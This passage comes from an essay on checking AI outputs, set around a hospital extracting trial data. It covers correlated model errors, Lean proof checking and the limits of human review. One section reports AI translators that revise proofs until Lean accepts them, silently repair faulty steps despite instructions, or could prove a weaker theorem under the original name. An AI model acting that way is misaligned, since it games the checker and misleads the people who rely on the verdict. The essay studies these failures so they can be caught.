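| 1% wrong, independent | 8 | 0.004 |
| 1% wrong, a fifth of it from a shared cause | 6 | 0.8 |
| 18% wrong, independent | 130 | 1.3 |

The shared cause makes unseen errors 200 times as common, yet the two versions conflict less often. A hospital that judged its table by how often the versions agreed would think the table had improved.

The last row uses the error rate that Vivekanantha and colleagues measured. Double-keying saves much less work at that rate, because the adjudicator has to settle almost a third of the table. Her own mistakes also matter. If she decides one conflict in 20 wrongly, the eight conflicts in the first row will leave 0.4 errors, a hundred times as many as the program misses.

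A second system is more likely to repeat some of the hospital's four errors than others. The swapped digits are a copying accident, so a second system would probably write 221 and conflict with the first. It might well repeat the other three. Both systems could misread a confusing table and take the control group's deaths, choose the first figure they find for patients who responded, or copy a percentage if the report makes it more prominent than the count.

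### Independent programmers, shared failures

Engineers once hoped to make software reliable by having separate teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the outputs. This hope relied on the kind of multiplication in the formula for U. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption behind it in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*.

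Students at two American universities worked separately from the same specification to write 27 versions of a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on one million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1 percent of the inputs.

Two or more versions failed on the same input in 1,255 cases. At the failure rates Knight and Leveson measured, independent failures would have coincided only about 130 times. The programmers worked separately, but their errors were not independent, because some inputs were hard to handle correctly and several people got them wrong.

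A second version is still useful even if errors coincide ten times as often as chance predicts. In the hospital's case, two systems with 1 percent errors would both be wrong on 0.4 values per table instead of 0.04. But the hospital has to measure how often the errors coincide, rather than just multiply the two error rates, because the table's safety depends almost entirely on that overlap.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

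Language models have more in common than those students did. Developers train them on much of the same text, with similar methods, and sometimes on each other's output. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60 percent of the time. With four options per question, models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.

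Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. But larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. This makes double-keying less effective as models improve, because the two versions conflict less often and a larger share of the remaining errors appears in both.

A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, while a wrong sample size could be almost any number. Two models that misread a trial report at random would rarely write the same number, so 60 percent may be too high for the hospital's table. It may be about right, or even too low, for values with an obvious wrong answer, such as the interim figure. If the hospital's two systems were both wrong on an average of 0.4 values per table and gave the same wrong answer for 60 percent of those, about one table in four would contain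 an error that the comparison missed.

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) provides more encouraging evidence. In its method, one model answers a question and a second model reads the answer without writing its own. A program then measures how low a probability the second model gave to each word or word fragment in the answer. For example, if the first model confidently but incorrectly gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, the second may give "1942" a low probability.

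They scored each signal by how often it gave a wrong answer a higher warning score than a right one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the second model's surprise scored 0.73 on average, compared with 0.59 for the first model's uncertainty about its own answer. So although the models' errors overlapped, the second model's surprise still provided information about the answer that the first model's uncertainty did not.

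The advantage depended on the task. On trivia questions with a supporting text, the first model's own uncertainty was sometimes the better signal. On MMLU, the second model didn't need to be more capable than the first, and models of similar size from different families worked well together. Gorbett and Jana also note that errors are easier to detect if the second model writes its own answer and the two answers are compared, although this takes 10 to 100 times as much computation. This method is double-keying, and the extra computation is small for a table of 400 values.

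All seven of their models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more errors, so the results may be too optimistic for the much larger models that a hospital would use in 2026.

Two runs of the same model are even less independent. Jensen, Danielsen and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction in systematic reviews*, had the model extract 484 items from 11 papers. It got 92.4 percent right. In a second session from a different account, it gave the same answer for 94.1 percent of the items. Two equally accurate sessions with independent errors would have differed on at least 14 percent of the items. These sessions differed on only 6 percent, so many of the errors must have occurred in both.

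### People and AI as the two extractors

A person and an AI probably make fewer of the same mistakes than two AI systems do. People get tired, skip rows and mistype, and a model is less likely to make those mistakes in the same places. Reviewers can combine human and AI work in several ways, some of which keep the two versions more independent than others.

In the most common arrangement, the AI extracts the data and a person checks it. Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Data Extraction With a Large Language Model*, tested this in six real systematic reviews with 63 studies and 9,341 items. One team checked data that versions of Anthropic's Claude had extracted, while another worked without AI. The people who judged the differences didn't know which team had produced which data.

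The team with AI was right on 91.0 percent of the items and the team without it on 89.0 percent. Major errors were about equally common, at 2.5 and 2.7 percent, and using AI saved a median of 41 minutes per study. These are good results for the AI, but the person who checked its work saw its answer first. She was checking visually, which worked badly in the typing experiments, though she was at least checking someone else's work.

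Reversing the roles so that the model reviews existing entries doesn't solve the problem. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model*, a model given this task caught almost none of the errors that the researchers had planted. In a blind design, the model extracts the value itself without seeing the existing entry, so it can't simply approve it. Jensen and colleagues used this design, giving the model only the papers and the questions and comparing its answers with those of two people who had worked independently.

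In a partly blind design, one version can still depend on the other without anyone noticing. If a second system reads only the page that the first one cited, it may catch a copying error, but it will miss a final figure on another page. It would be safer for the hospital to give both extractors only the full reports and the column definitions. The adjudicator could then see both values and their passages without learning which came from the AI, so that her opinion of AI doesn't influence her decision.

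The hospital could also measure how often errors coincide. A third person could redo the extraction for a random sample of cells where the two versions agree, without seeing the agreed values. If she checked 100 such cells and found no errors, the true error rate among them all could still be as high as 3 percent, or about 12 errors in the whole table. A sample from one table is therefore too small to confirm the figure of 0.8, and the hospital would have to collect results over many tables.

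### Comparing prose

A program can easily compare two numbers but not two summaries. If two AI systems each write a page about the hospital's 20 trials, almost every sentence will differ, even if both pages are correct. The adjudicator would have to read both in full, and the real conflicts would be as hard to find as errors in a single text.

Even short text fields cause problems. *Clinical trial data integrity*, in Applied Clinical Trials, describes a fertility trial in which double-keying revealed 950 errors in 229,152 values, mainly in text fields. In the experiment by Gartlehner and colleagues, the two teams' versions differed on 22.8 percent of the items, but their error rates add up to only 20 percent, so on some items both versions were probably acceptable and differed only in wording or detail. Each false conflict takes up the adjudicator's time and makes her less likely to take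 the next conflict seriously.

Restricting what the extractors can write makes their versions comparable again. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for planning clinical trials, recommends standard codes and unambiguous terms to reduce errors and variation between observers. Each column in the hospital's table could specify a unit, a time point and whether to use the interim or final analysis. It could also have separate codes for "not reported" and "not applicable", since extractors might otherwise leave the cell blank in both cases.

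The summary needs an extra step. Before writing any prose, each system could fill in a short form for every claim it intends to make. With invented entries, two such forms might look like this:

| Field | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Deaths | Deaths |
| Time point | 12 months | 12 months |
| Direction | Fewer with the drug | Fewer with the drug |
| Trials combined | 18 | 17 |
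| Serious harms reported | None | Liver injury in 3 trials |

A program can mark the last two rows at once. The adjudicator settles them, and one system writes the summary from the agreed form. Someone still has to check the summary against the form, but that is much less work than checking it against 20 trial reports.

Conflicts can also expose faults in the instructions. Haaf and colleagues point out that comparing two typists' markup (the labels for headings, paragraphs and typefaces) can reveal ambiguities in the labelling rules. If the hospital's two versions disagree in the same column for many trials, the column's definition is probably unclear, and rewriting it will help more than settling the conflicts one by one.

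A form can also lead both systems to omit the same information. Two extractors could agree on every cell of the hospital's original table without mentioning the liver injuries, because the table has no column for them. The row for serious harms can expose this kind of omission because it requires a list instead of a value that someone chose in advance. If only one system lists the liver injuries, a program can find the conflict, but there is no conflict to find if both leave them out.

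## The case for machine checking, with people reviewing the specification

Double-keying cuts a checker's work to the places where two versions differ, but it misses any error that both versions share. Advocates of machine checking want a program to test the output itself, so that a person reads only what the program cannot check, above all the specification of what counts as correct. This already works in mathematics for proofs far too long for anyone to read. The main danger is that a program will approve an output that meets the wrong specification.

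### Certificates

Some answers become much easier to check when they come with a certificate, an extra piece of output that a simple program can test. Suppose an AI reports that 8,051 is not a prime number. Someone with only that answer could try dividing by each prime in turn, but wouldn't find a factor until the 23rd, 83. If the AI adds "83 × 97", a single multiplication confirms the answer. The path through Fok and Weld's maze is also a certificate, and *Automation and Validation* mentions others for optimisation problems, equations and prime numbers.

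The check doesn't depend on trusting whoever found the certificate. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) point out in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* that a mistake by the finder can make a check fail but can't make a false statement pass. If the AI had written "83 × 87", the program would have computed 7,221 and rejected it. An AI critic, by contrast, can approve a bad answer.

A certificate supports only one exact claim. Multiplying 83 by 97 to get 8,051 proves that 8,051 isn't prime, but not that 83 and 97 are, so a reader who wants the complete factorisation needs two more certificates, one for each factor.

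### What a proof assistant guarantees

A proof assistant does the same for any claim someone can write in its formal language. The results below use Lean, in which an author writes a statement and its proof as code. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. If the kernel accepts the proof, the statement is true given those axioms, however long or strange the proof is. The author could still have added an axiom or left a gap, which Lean marks with the word "sorry", but a program can list these.

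Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard describes his attempt to check the proof. He ran it through Lean rather than trying to read it. His own machine ran out of memory, so he borrowed one with 96 processor cores.

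Someone still has to read the statement. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's theorem that looks right and covers all natural numbers a, b and c. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, but it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would discover this mistake when nobody could prove the statement, but a misstatement that happened to be true could be proved without anyone noticing the error.

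The reader also has to check every definition the statement uses. People have carefully checked the definitions in Mathlib, Lean's main library, but it doesn't cover all of mathematics. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of a large class of algebraic structures. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated code define the terms in its statement. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. He considers the existence of a proof the best evidence that the statement is right. That is reasonable here, because a wrong entry in a list that has to be complete would probably make the theorem false. A proof would be poor evidence if a mistake in the definitions could make the statement easier to prove.

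The kernel can also have bugs, and Lean has had at least one that affected its soundness, its guarantee against false proofs. *Automation and Validation* argues that people are far more likely to prove the wrong statement than to have the prover accept a bad proof, since the proof would have to be wrong in exactly the way a bug allows. This argument is convincing for honest mistakes, but less so for an AI that has learned to get its proofs accepted by any means.

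### What people examined in November 2026

On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which is about polytopes, flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. The diameter of a polytope is the number of edges on the shortest route between the two corners that are farthest apart. The conjecture was that a polytope's diameter is never larger than some fixed polynomial in the numbers of dimensions and flat sides (Kalai, 2026, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*). OpenAI's model proved that, for every such polynomial, some polytope has a larger diameter.

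The paper is 57 pages long (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*). The optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts accepted the result without looking at the proof because it came with a Lean certificate. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts instead examined what the result means for the simplex method, a standard way of solving optimisation problems that in theory walks along the edges of a polytope. If the polytope has a huge diameter, that suggests the walk can be very slow.

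Huiberts concluded that the practical relevance is limited. The smallest polytope in the construction has about 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions, a figure Huiberts got from an AI, and real software uses shortcuts such as slightly shifting the constraints. Lean could not have checked this conclusion, which depends on how people write and use the software. Experts still want to study the work, and Kalai mentions plans for an online seminar.

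Anthropic's machine-checked results on lattice cryptography, published six days later, needed more interpretation. Lattice cryptography is a leading way to protect data against future quantum computers. The main result is a quantum algorithm that attacks some lattice problems in roughly n^(c · log n) steps, where n measures the size of a lattice's structured components and c is a constant. For large n, this is far fewer steps than cryptographers had thought necessary.

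The theorem describes how the number of steps an attack takes grows with n, but a security standard has to withstand attacks at one particular n. The US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA use n = 256, for which the formula gives 2^(64c) steps, with logarithms to base 2. The same form of growth would give 2⁶⁴ steps if c were 1, which is within reach of large computers today, and 2¹⁰²⁴ if c were 16, which is far beyond any conceivable machine.

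A panel of cryptographers therefore had to estimate how many operations the attack would actually take. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), they concluded that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the two standards. They also noted that the stronger versions add components but keep n at 256, so the theorem's speed-up doesn't apply to how the standards scale. They recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, but expected the attack to improve.

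Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised organisations that already use the standards to do nothing for now, because replacing keys in a hurry is riskier than keeping them. This advice does not follow from the theorem alone. The machine check let the experts spend their time on questions like this instead of looking for mistakes in the proofs.

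### The claim and what the tool ran

Eigner and colleagues distinguish between the author's claim, the artifact a tool runs, and the verdict the tool gives. A reliable tool ensures that the verdict is right about the artifact, but not that the artifact matches the claim. For example, a statistical script might run without errors but use a different sample or test from the one the paper describes.

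Their example is the claim that the largest value of x · e^(−x), for x ≥ 0, is 0.37. The exact maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679, so their system split the claim into two versions before running any tool, one in which 0.37 is exact and one in which it is rounded. Lean disproved the first and proved the second, but only the claim's author knows which one she meant.

The same gap appeared in a collection of more than 700 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Lean code accompanied 290 of the theorems, but Buzzard reports that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, while its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that Lean had checked the main result.

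A December release left a similar gap. OpenAI's model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by finding an exotic sphere, a space that matches the four-dimensional sphere under continuous maps but not under smooth ones. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the Lean proof covers one such sphere, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The six accompanying papers also claim infinitely many such spheres, and the lead paper's argument differs from the Lean proof's.

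Developers can help by listing these differences themselves. In Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), Richard DeMillo warns that formal correctness doesn't make a proof equivalent to every published claim, and he links to Anthropic's file of departures for the lattice papers. Such a list is a useful intermediate artifact because it shows readers where the machine check may not apply.

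### Revising until the checker accepts

An AI that translates a written proof into Lean usually gets many attempts. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes the process as a loop. The AI revises its Lean proof, using the written proof as a guide, and submits it to Lean. If Lean rejects it, the AI revises it again. Nothing in the loop tests whether the Lean proof still follows the written one.

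GPT-6 Astra was given a faulty proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the expression equals 1. When asked to write the proof in Lean, the model used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Whoever wrote the faulty proof could have taken Lean's acceptance as confirmation of the original argument.

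The theorem stayed the same in this case. If the AI can also revise the statement, it may prove a different theorem. Suppose it can't prove Fermat's Last Theorem for every n above 2. It could add the condition that n is a multiple of 4, a case that Fermat himself could prove, and Lean would accept the proof. The theorem could still be named "FermatsLastTheorem" in the code.

Bastounis and colleagues found a subtler change in OpenAI's work on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One lemma in OpenAI's paper limits the size of a function's first m derivatives by using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean version needs m + 5, so it is weaker. The main theorem still holds because Lean checked a complete proof of it, but Lean did not check the proof in the paper.

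Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing. This result rules out a perfect translator, but it gives little information about how often a good one fails.

### How often the translation is wrong

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent built on GPT-5.2 on 227 statements from university textbooks. The agent produced valid Lean code for 198 of them, but human reviewers found that at least 54 of the 198, or 27 percent, differed in meaning from the textbook. The agent produced so much valid code mainly because it could see Lean's error messages, but nearly half of the additional valid statements it produced with them failed the researchers' test of meaning.

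Newer models make far fewer mistakes. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each translated the same statements in a single attempt. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 of their valid translations, but a later review found that only 4 were real errors. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two reviewing models, so it partly judged its own work, and the review did not cover errors in translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted. Even so, the 27 percent rate is out of date for short statements.

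Whole papers give a translator more chances to make mistakes. In *Paper2Lean* (2026), four experts compared an AI system's Lean statements with 20 research papers. Most of the statements were faithful, but the experts found 21 unfaithful ones in seven of the papers. They found no discrepancies in the other 13. Lean had accepted all of the code, and none of the proofs had gaps.

*LeanSide* (2026) suggests that translation is least reliable when the original contains a mistake. The system translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged that it had changed the meaning of 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2 percent) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19 percent). One main cause was that the system repaired faulty steps that Lean rejected, despite an instruction to preserve the student's meaning. A checker that repairs errors before checking them will catch fewer errors than its perfect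 logic suggests.

### Rules for agents and software

Machine checking is also possible outside mathematics. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses it to judge AI agents. A language model turns the user's instructions into formal rules, which are similar to the requirement lists for web agents but written so that a program can test them. The system then extracts simple facts from the record of the agent's actions, using ordinary code where possible and the model otherwise. Finally, a program called a solver checks whether the facts satisfy the rules.

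In the paper's example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800, and if she flies, the hotel booking must start on the day she arrives. The agent books a flight for $450 that arrives on March 16 and a hotel for $300 from March 15. The total of $750 is within the budget, but the solver rejects the trip because the hotel booking starts a day early.

FormalJudge performed 16.6 percent better on average than a language model that judged the records directly. A majority vote of three AI models decided which verdicts counted as correct, and one of those models was also the judge in the main comparison, so the figure measures agreement with AI rather than with people.

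Since the solver handles the logic, the remaining errors have to come from translating the user's intent or extracting the facts. The Paris example contains a translation error. The user wants her hotel booking to start on the day she arrives, but the formal rule requires only that it start no earlier than that. A booking from March 18 would pass and leave her without a room for two nights. A reader could easily approve the rule because it looks sensible and gives the right result for the one trip in the example.

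Programmers face the same problem with tests, which specify a program's behavior by example. A program can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody thought to include. Eigner and colleagues cite work in which researchers made the tests in a standard coding benchmark more thorough, and a substantial share of the solutions that had passed then failed.

A formal specification can cover every possible input, but only under its stated assumptions. *Automation and Validation* describes formally verified software for preventing collisions between aircraft. The proof assumed that two objects flew at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude, which real aircraft don't do. The proof was correct, but a reviewer could have found the problem by reading the assumptions.

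### Do people notice a wrong specification?

The evidence on this is thin. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, three reviewers independently judged whether Lean statements matched the textbook. Each pair of reviewers agreed on between 76 and 91 percent of the cases. If every case has a right answer, one reviewer was wrong in each disagreement, so the average error rate was at least 4 percent for the pair that agreed most and 12 percent for the pair that agreed least. The statements were short, and the reviewers had the original text to compare them with. Some disagreements were about what counts as faithful, such as whether a Lean statement has to spell out a property that its definitions already guarantee.

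None of these studies planted errors in specifications and measured how many of them reviewers found, so they don't show what share people catch. The closest comparison may be with the spreadsheet inspectors, who were worse at finding planning errors than execution errors. A wrong specification is a planning error, because the machine correctly carries out the wrong idea. If people have the same difficulty with specifications, machine checking removes the execution errors, which they are better at finding, and leaves them to find the planning errors.

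A person can give a short specification much more attention than the full output. *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, by Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, advises mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements even if an AI writes all their code. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research that AI has translated into Lean, shows the original statements beside the Lean versions and warns that a human still has to check that they match.

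Eigner and colleagues suggest two further aids. The first is to translate the artifact back into a literal sentence, such as "the code checks the identity for a = 2, b = 3 only". This can immediately expose a narrow check, but the AI that writes the sentence may repeat its original misreading. The second is to change one condition or number and run the check again. For the Paris trip, a program could move the hotel booking to March 18. The rule would still accept the booking, so the user would see that the rule doesn't express what she wanted. The researchers have not measured how many errors either method catches.

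### A recalculation script for the hospital

The hospital could have a script recalculate every value in its table that can be derived from other values. Suppose the AI also extracts the size of each group and the relative risk of death, which is the death rate in the treated group divided by the rate in the control group. The trial with the wrong death count has 150 patients in each group and reports a relative risk of 0.61. The script would divide 31/150 by 31/150, get 1.00 instead of 0.61, and flag the trial. With the correct count of 19 deaths, it would get 0.61.

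| Error | What the script tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 212 patients instead of 221 | The two groups add up to the total | Flagged |
| Control group's deaths in the treated group's cell | The relative risk matches the report | Flagged |
| Interim figure for patients who responded | The number is no larger than the group | Passes |
| Percentage in a column of counts | The number is no larger than the group | Passes |
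| Liver injuries missing | Nothing | Passes |

The script flags two errors that looked normal to a reader, and its accuracy doesn't decline as it works through the correct cells. But it can check a number only if the report also prints a second number that depends on it, and many trial reports don't. It would also flag a correctly copied cell if the report contained a misprint, so a person has to look at the source before changing anything.

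Recalculating the summary from the table catches mistakes in the addition but not in the data. Suppose 400 patients died in the treated groups across all 20 trials, but one cell has 31 deaths instead of 19, so the table adds up to 412. If the summary also gives 412, the script will report a match. A second statistics program would get 412 as well. Eigner and colleagues note that agreement between two such programs shows that the calculation is right for the given data and plan, but not that the plan is the right one.

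The hospital can add rules as it learns about new kinds of error. A script could catch the fourth error by flagging any count that has a percent sign after it in the quoted passage. To catch the interim figure, the hospital has to change the specification. If the column's definition is just "patients who responded", 64 is a correct entry, and no program will flag it. The column needs a stricter definition, as it did for double-keying, and the AI has to record which analysis each figure comes from.

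The hospital's statistician would have 20 column definitions and perhaps ten rules to read, or about 30 items instead of 400. She would contribute most by asking what the list leaves out. For example, it doesn't mention liver injuries. She may be more likely to notice that in a page of definitions than in a table of numbers, but only if she already has reason to think the drug could harm the liver.

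## The case that human checking gives false assurance

Even with machine checking, the hospital's statistician must approve about 30 definitions and rules, and the other approaches also end with a person's approval. Sceptics think this approval is often worth little, because people miss errors when errors are rare and defer to systems that are usually right. In their view, a human signature mostly makes a faulty output look safe.

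### Rules that require a human

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms and concluded that people can't do the job these policies give them. Green argues that the policies therefore legitimise faulty algorithms, because an agency can point to its human safeguard instead of fixing or abandoning the algorithm. When something goes wrong, the person who approved the decision takes the blame instead of the agency and the company that sold the system.

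Overseers' working conditions make this worse. Green said in the Financial Times that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as the default safeguard in US proposals for government AI, from the White House's policy framework to state bills. Companies also rely on human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 AI agent systems in use, 74 percent of which depended mainly on human evaluation.

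Green would require an agency to first justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification and evidence before the agency could adopt the system. This proposal allows human checking where someone has shown that it catches errors, and much of the dispute is therefore about what the experiments show.

### Why people miss rare errors

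Airport screeners and radiologists look for things that are almost never there. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an artificial baggage search in which the miss rate was four times as high when 1 percent of the bags contained a target as when half did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence before they report one, and they often stop searching sooner.

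Signal detection theory shows how large the effect could be for a checker who only wants to make as few mistakes as possible. Suppose each cell in the hospital's table gives the reviewer an impression of how wrong it looks. Impressions of correct cells vary around 0 and those of faulty cells around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Her d′ is then 2, about what Irons and colleagues' volunteers achieved with the full article. She marks every cell whose impression exceeds a threshold t. To minimise her total number of mistakes, she should mark a cell only when it is more likely to be wrong than right, which puts the threshold at:

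t = d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

Here p is the prevalence of errors. Her hit rate is the share of the normal curve above t − d′, and her false alarm rate is the share above t.

| Prevalence | Threshold | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% |

She can tell right from wrong equally well in every row. But at the hospital's prevalence of 1 percent, she would find on average 0.4 of the four errors. If she kept the threshold from the first row, she would find more than three, but she would also mark about 63 correct cells as wrong and make far more mistakes in total.

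The hospital presumably considers a wrong death count worse than an unnecessary second look. If the reviewer treats a missed error as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, her threshold drops to 1.8. She then finds 58 percent of the errors and wrongly marks about 14 cells. Judging reviewers by plain accuracy, which counts both kinds of mistake equally, encourages them to miss errors.

People don't seem to miss as many targets as the formula predicts, but making targets rarer in laboratory searches still typically raises miss rates from about 10 percent to 30 or 40 percent. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) cites miss rates as high as 30 percent for radiologists and 95 percent for baggage screeners, though rarity is probably not the only cause.

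### Feedback and the shifting threshold

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches where 40 to 60 percent of displays contained a target to searches where only 1 to 30 percent did. At low prevalence, people's criterion, which measures their reluctance to report a target, rose by 1.8 standard deviations. Their sensitivity, or d′, did not change significantly. The criterion rose more when the gap in prevalence was larger, and the rise did not differ significantly between professionals and non-professionals.

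The criterion rose much more when people learned after each display whether they had been right. When targets are rare, the feedback is usually that there was nothing to find, so people keep learning that "no" is a safe answer. In some experiments, including one on road hazards and one on cancerous blood cells, the shift appeared only with feedback.

This weakens the sceptics' case somewhat, because people who review AI outputs seldom learn straight away whether each judgement was right. The average shift may also be overestimated. Smaller studies reported bigger effects, a common sign of publication bias, and more than half of the eligible comparisons were left out for lack of data. However, a reviewer can expect few errors without feedback. Telling her that the AI is 99 percent accurate might have much the same effect, although none of these experiments tested that.

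All of them used images, and checking a cell against a trial report is a different task. The formula applies to any yes-or-no judgement on uncertain evidence, so a similar shift is likely, but its size is unknown.

Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed experiments in which students classified white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10 percent of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51 percent of them, and a majority vote of seven students appeared to miss even more. If each voter is more likely than not to miss an error, the majority is even more likely to miss it. A hospital with several reviewers should therefore recheck any cell that one of them marks, as Panko's groups did when they pooled their findings, and accept the extra false alarms.

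### Deferring to a system that is usually right

Someone checking an AI's work sees the AI's answer, unlike a baggage screener, who starts with only an X-ray image. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues tested how such answers influence 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

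| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

These figures don't show how the radiologists would have done without any suggestion, so part of the gap could be due to correct suggestions helping them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports another experiment, in which 223 health professionals diagnosed simulated cases. Wrong AI advice made them significantly less accurate than they were unaided.

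The same review reports that people defer more when an AI's output is harder to verify. This supports the case for intermediate artifacts, because it suggests that easier checks would make people defer less. But according to the review, explanations don't reliably reduce deference and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

Trust also affects whether people check at all. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 13 percent of those who answered an open question about checking said they always check. Another 11 percent said they check when something looks suspicious, and some wrote that they had checked at first but stopped as they came to trust the AI. Kelley and colleagues point out that people who wait for something suspicious won't check an output whose only errors are hard to spot. All four of the hospital's wrong values might not have looked suspicious.

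### What professionals catch in AI drafts

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors correct errors in replies that an AI has drafted for them. According to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians received 18 patient messages with draft replies, which they could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained errors. Medical publisher epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors, which implies that only roughly 25 to 35 percent handled them adequately.

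The teaching experts in *EduPanel* did a little better, catching 44 percent of the errors planted in an AI's ratings of videos. The 12 experts knew that the AI could be wrong and had been told to verify its ratings rather than copy them. The researchers had kept only the 26 errors that an expert could verify from the video, and each changed the AI's original rating by at least two points on a five-point scale. The experts caught 29 percent of the two-point errors and only 55 percent of the four-point errors, the largest possible on the scale.

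More than a fifth of the drafts and ratings in both experiments were also wrong, compared with 1 percent of the hospital's cells, so the prevalence effect should have been weaker than it would be for the hospital.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a similar problem in software oversight. In a controlled study, 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed those defects.

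Some results from practice are better. *For the record*, a review of AI documentation in healthcare, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. But these errors were very common, and a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence, which makes it easier to notice. Omissions may be particularly hard for clinicians to find, according to the same review.

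Errors in AI-written records aren't always rare. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of UK family doctors, 44 percent of the 141 who used AI scribes reported finding errors in 10 to 30 percent of the documentation. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live trials of AI-drafted replies, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they sent. These clinicians were clearly reading at least some of the drafts, but a clinician who shortens a message and softens its tone can still leave a wrong dose in it.

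Nobody seems to have measured how many AI scribe errors doctors miss in normal use. *From authoring to editing* (2026) notes that studies of AI scribes have mostly measured documentation time and workload, not whether clinicians catch the errors. Green's objection applies strongly here, because hospitals rely on doctors' review without knowing what share of errors it catches.

### Planting errors on purpose

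Airports already plant fake threats using Threat Image Projection, software that adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray of a real bag and notifies the screener as soon as she finds it. They use it mainly for training and monitoring, but it might also help screeners find real threats by making threats seem less rare.

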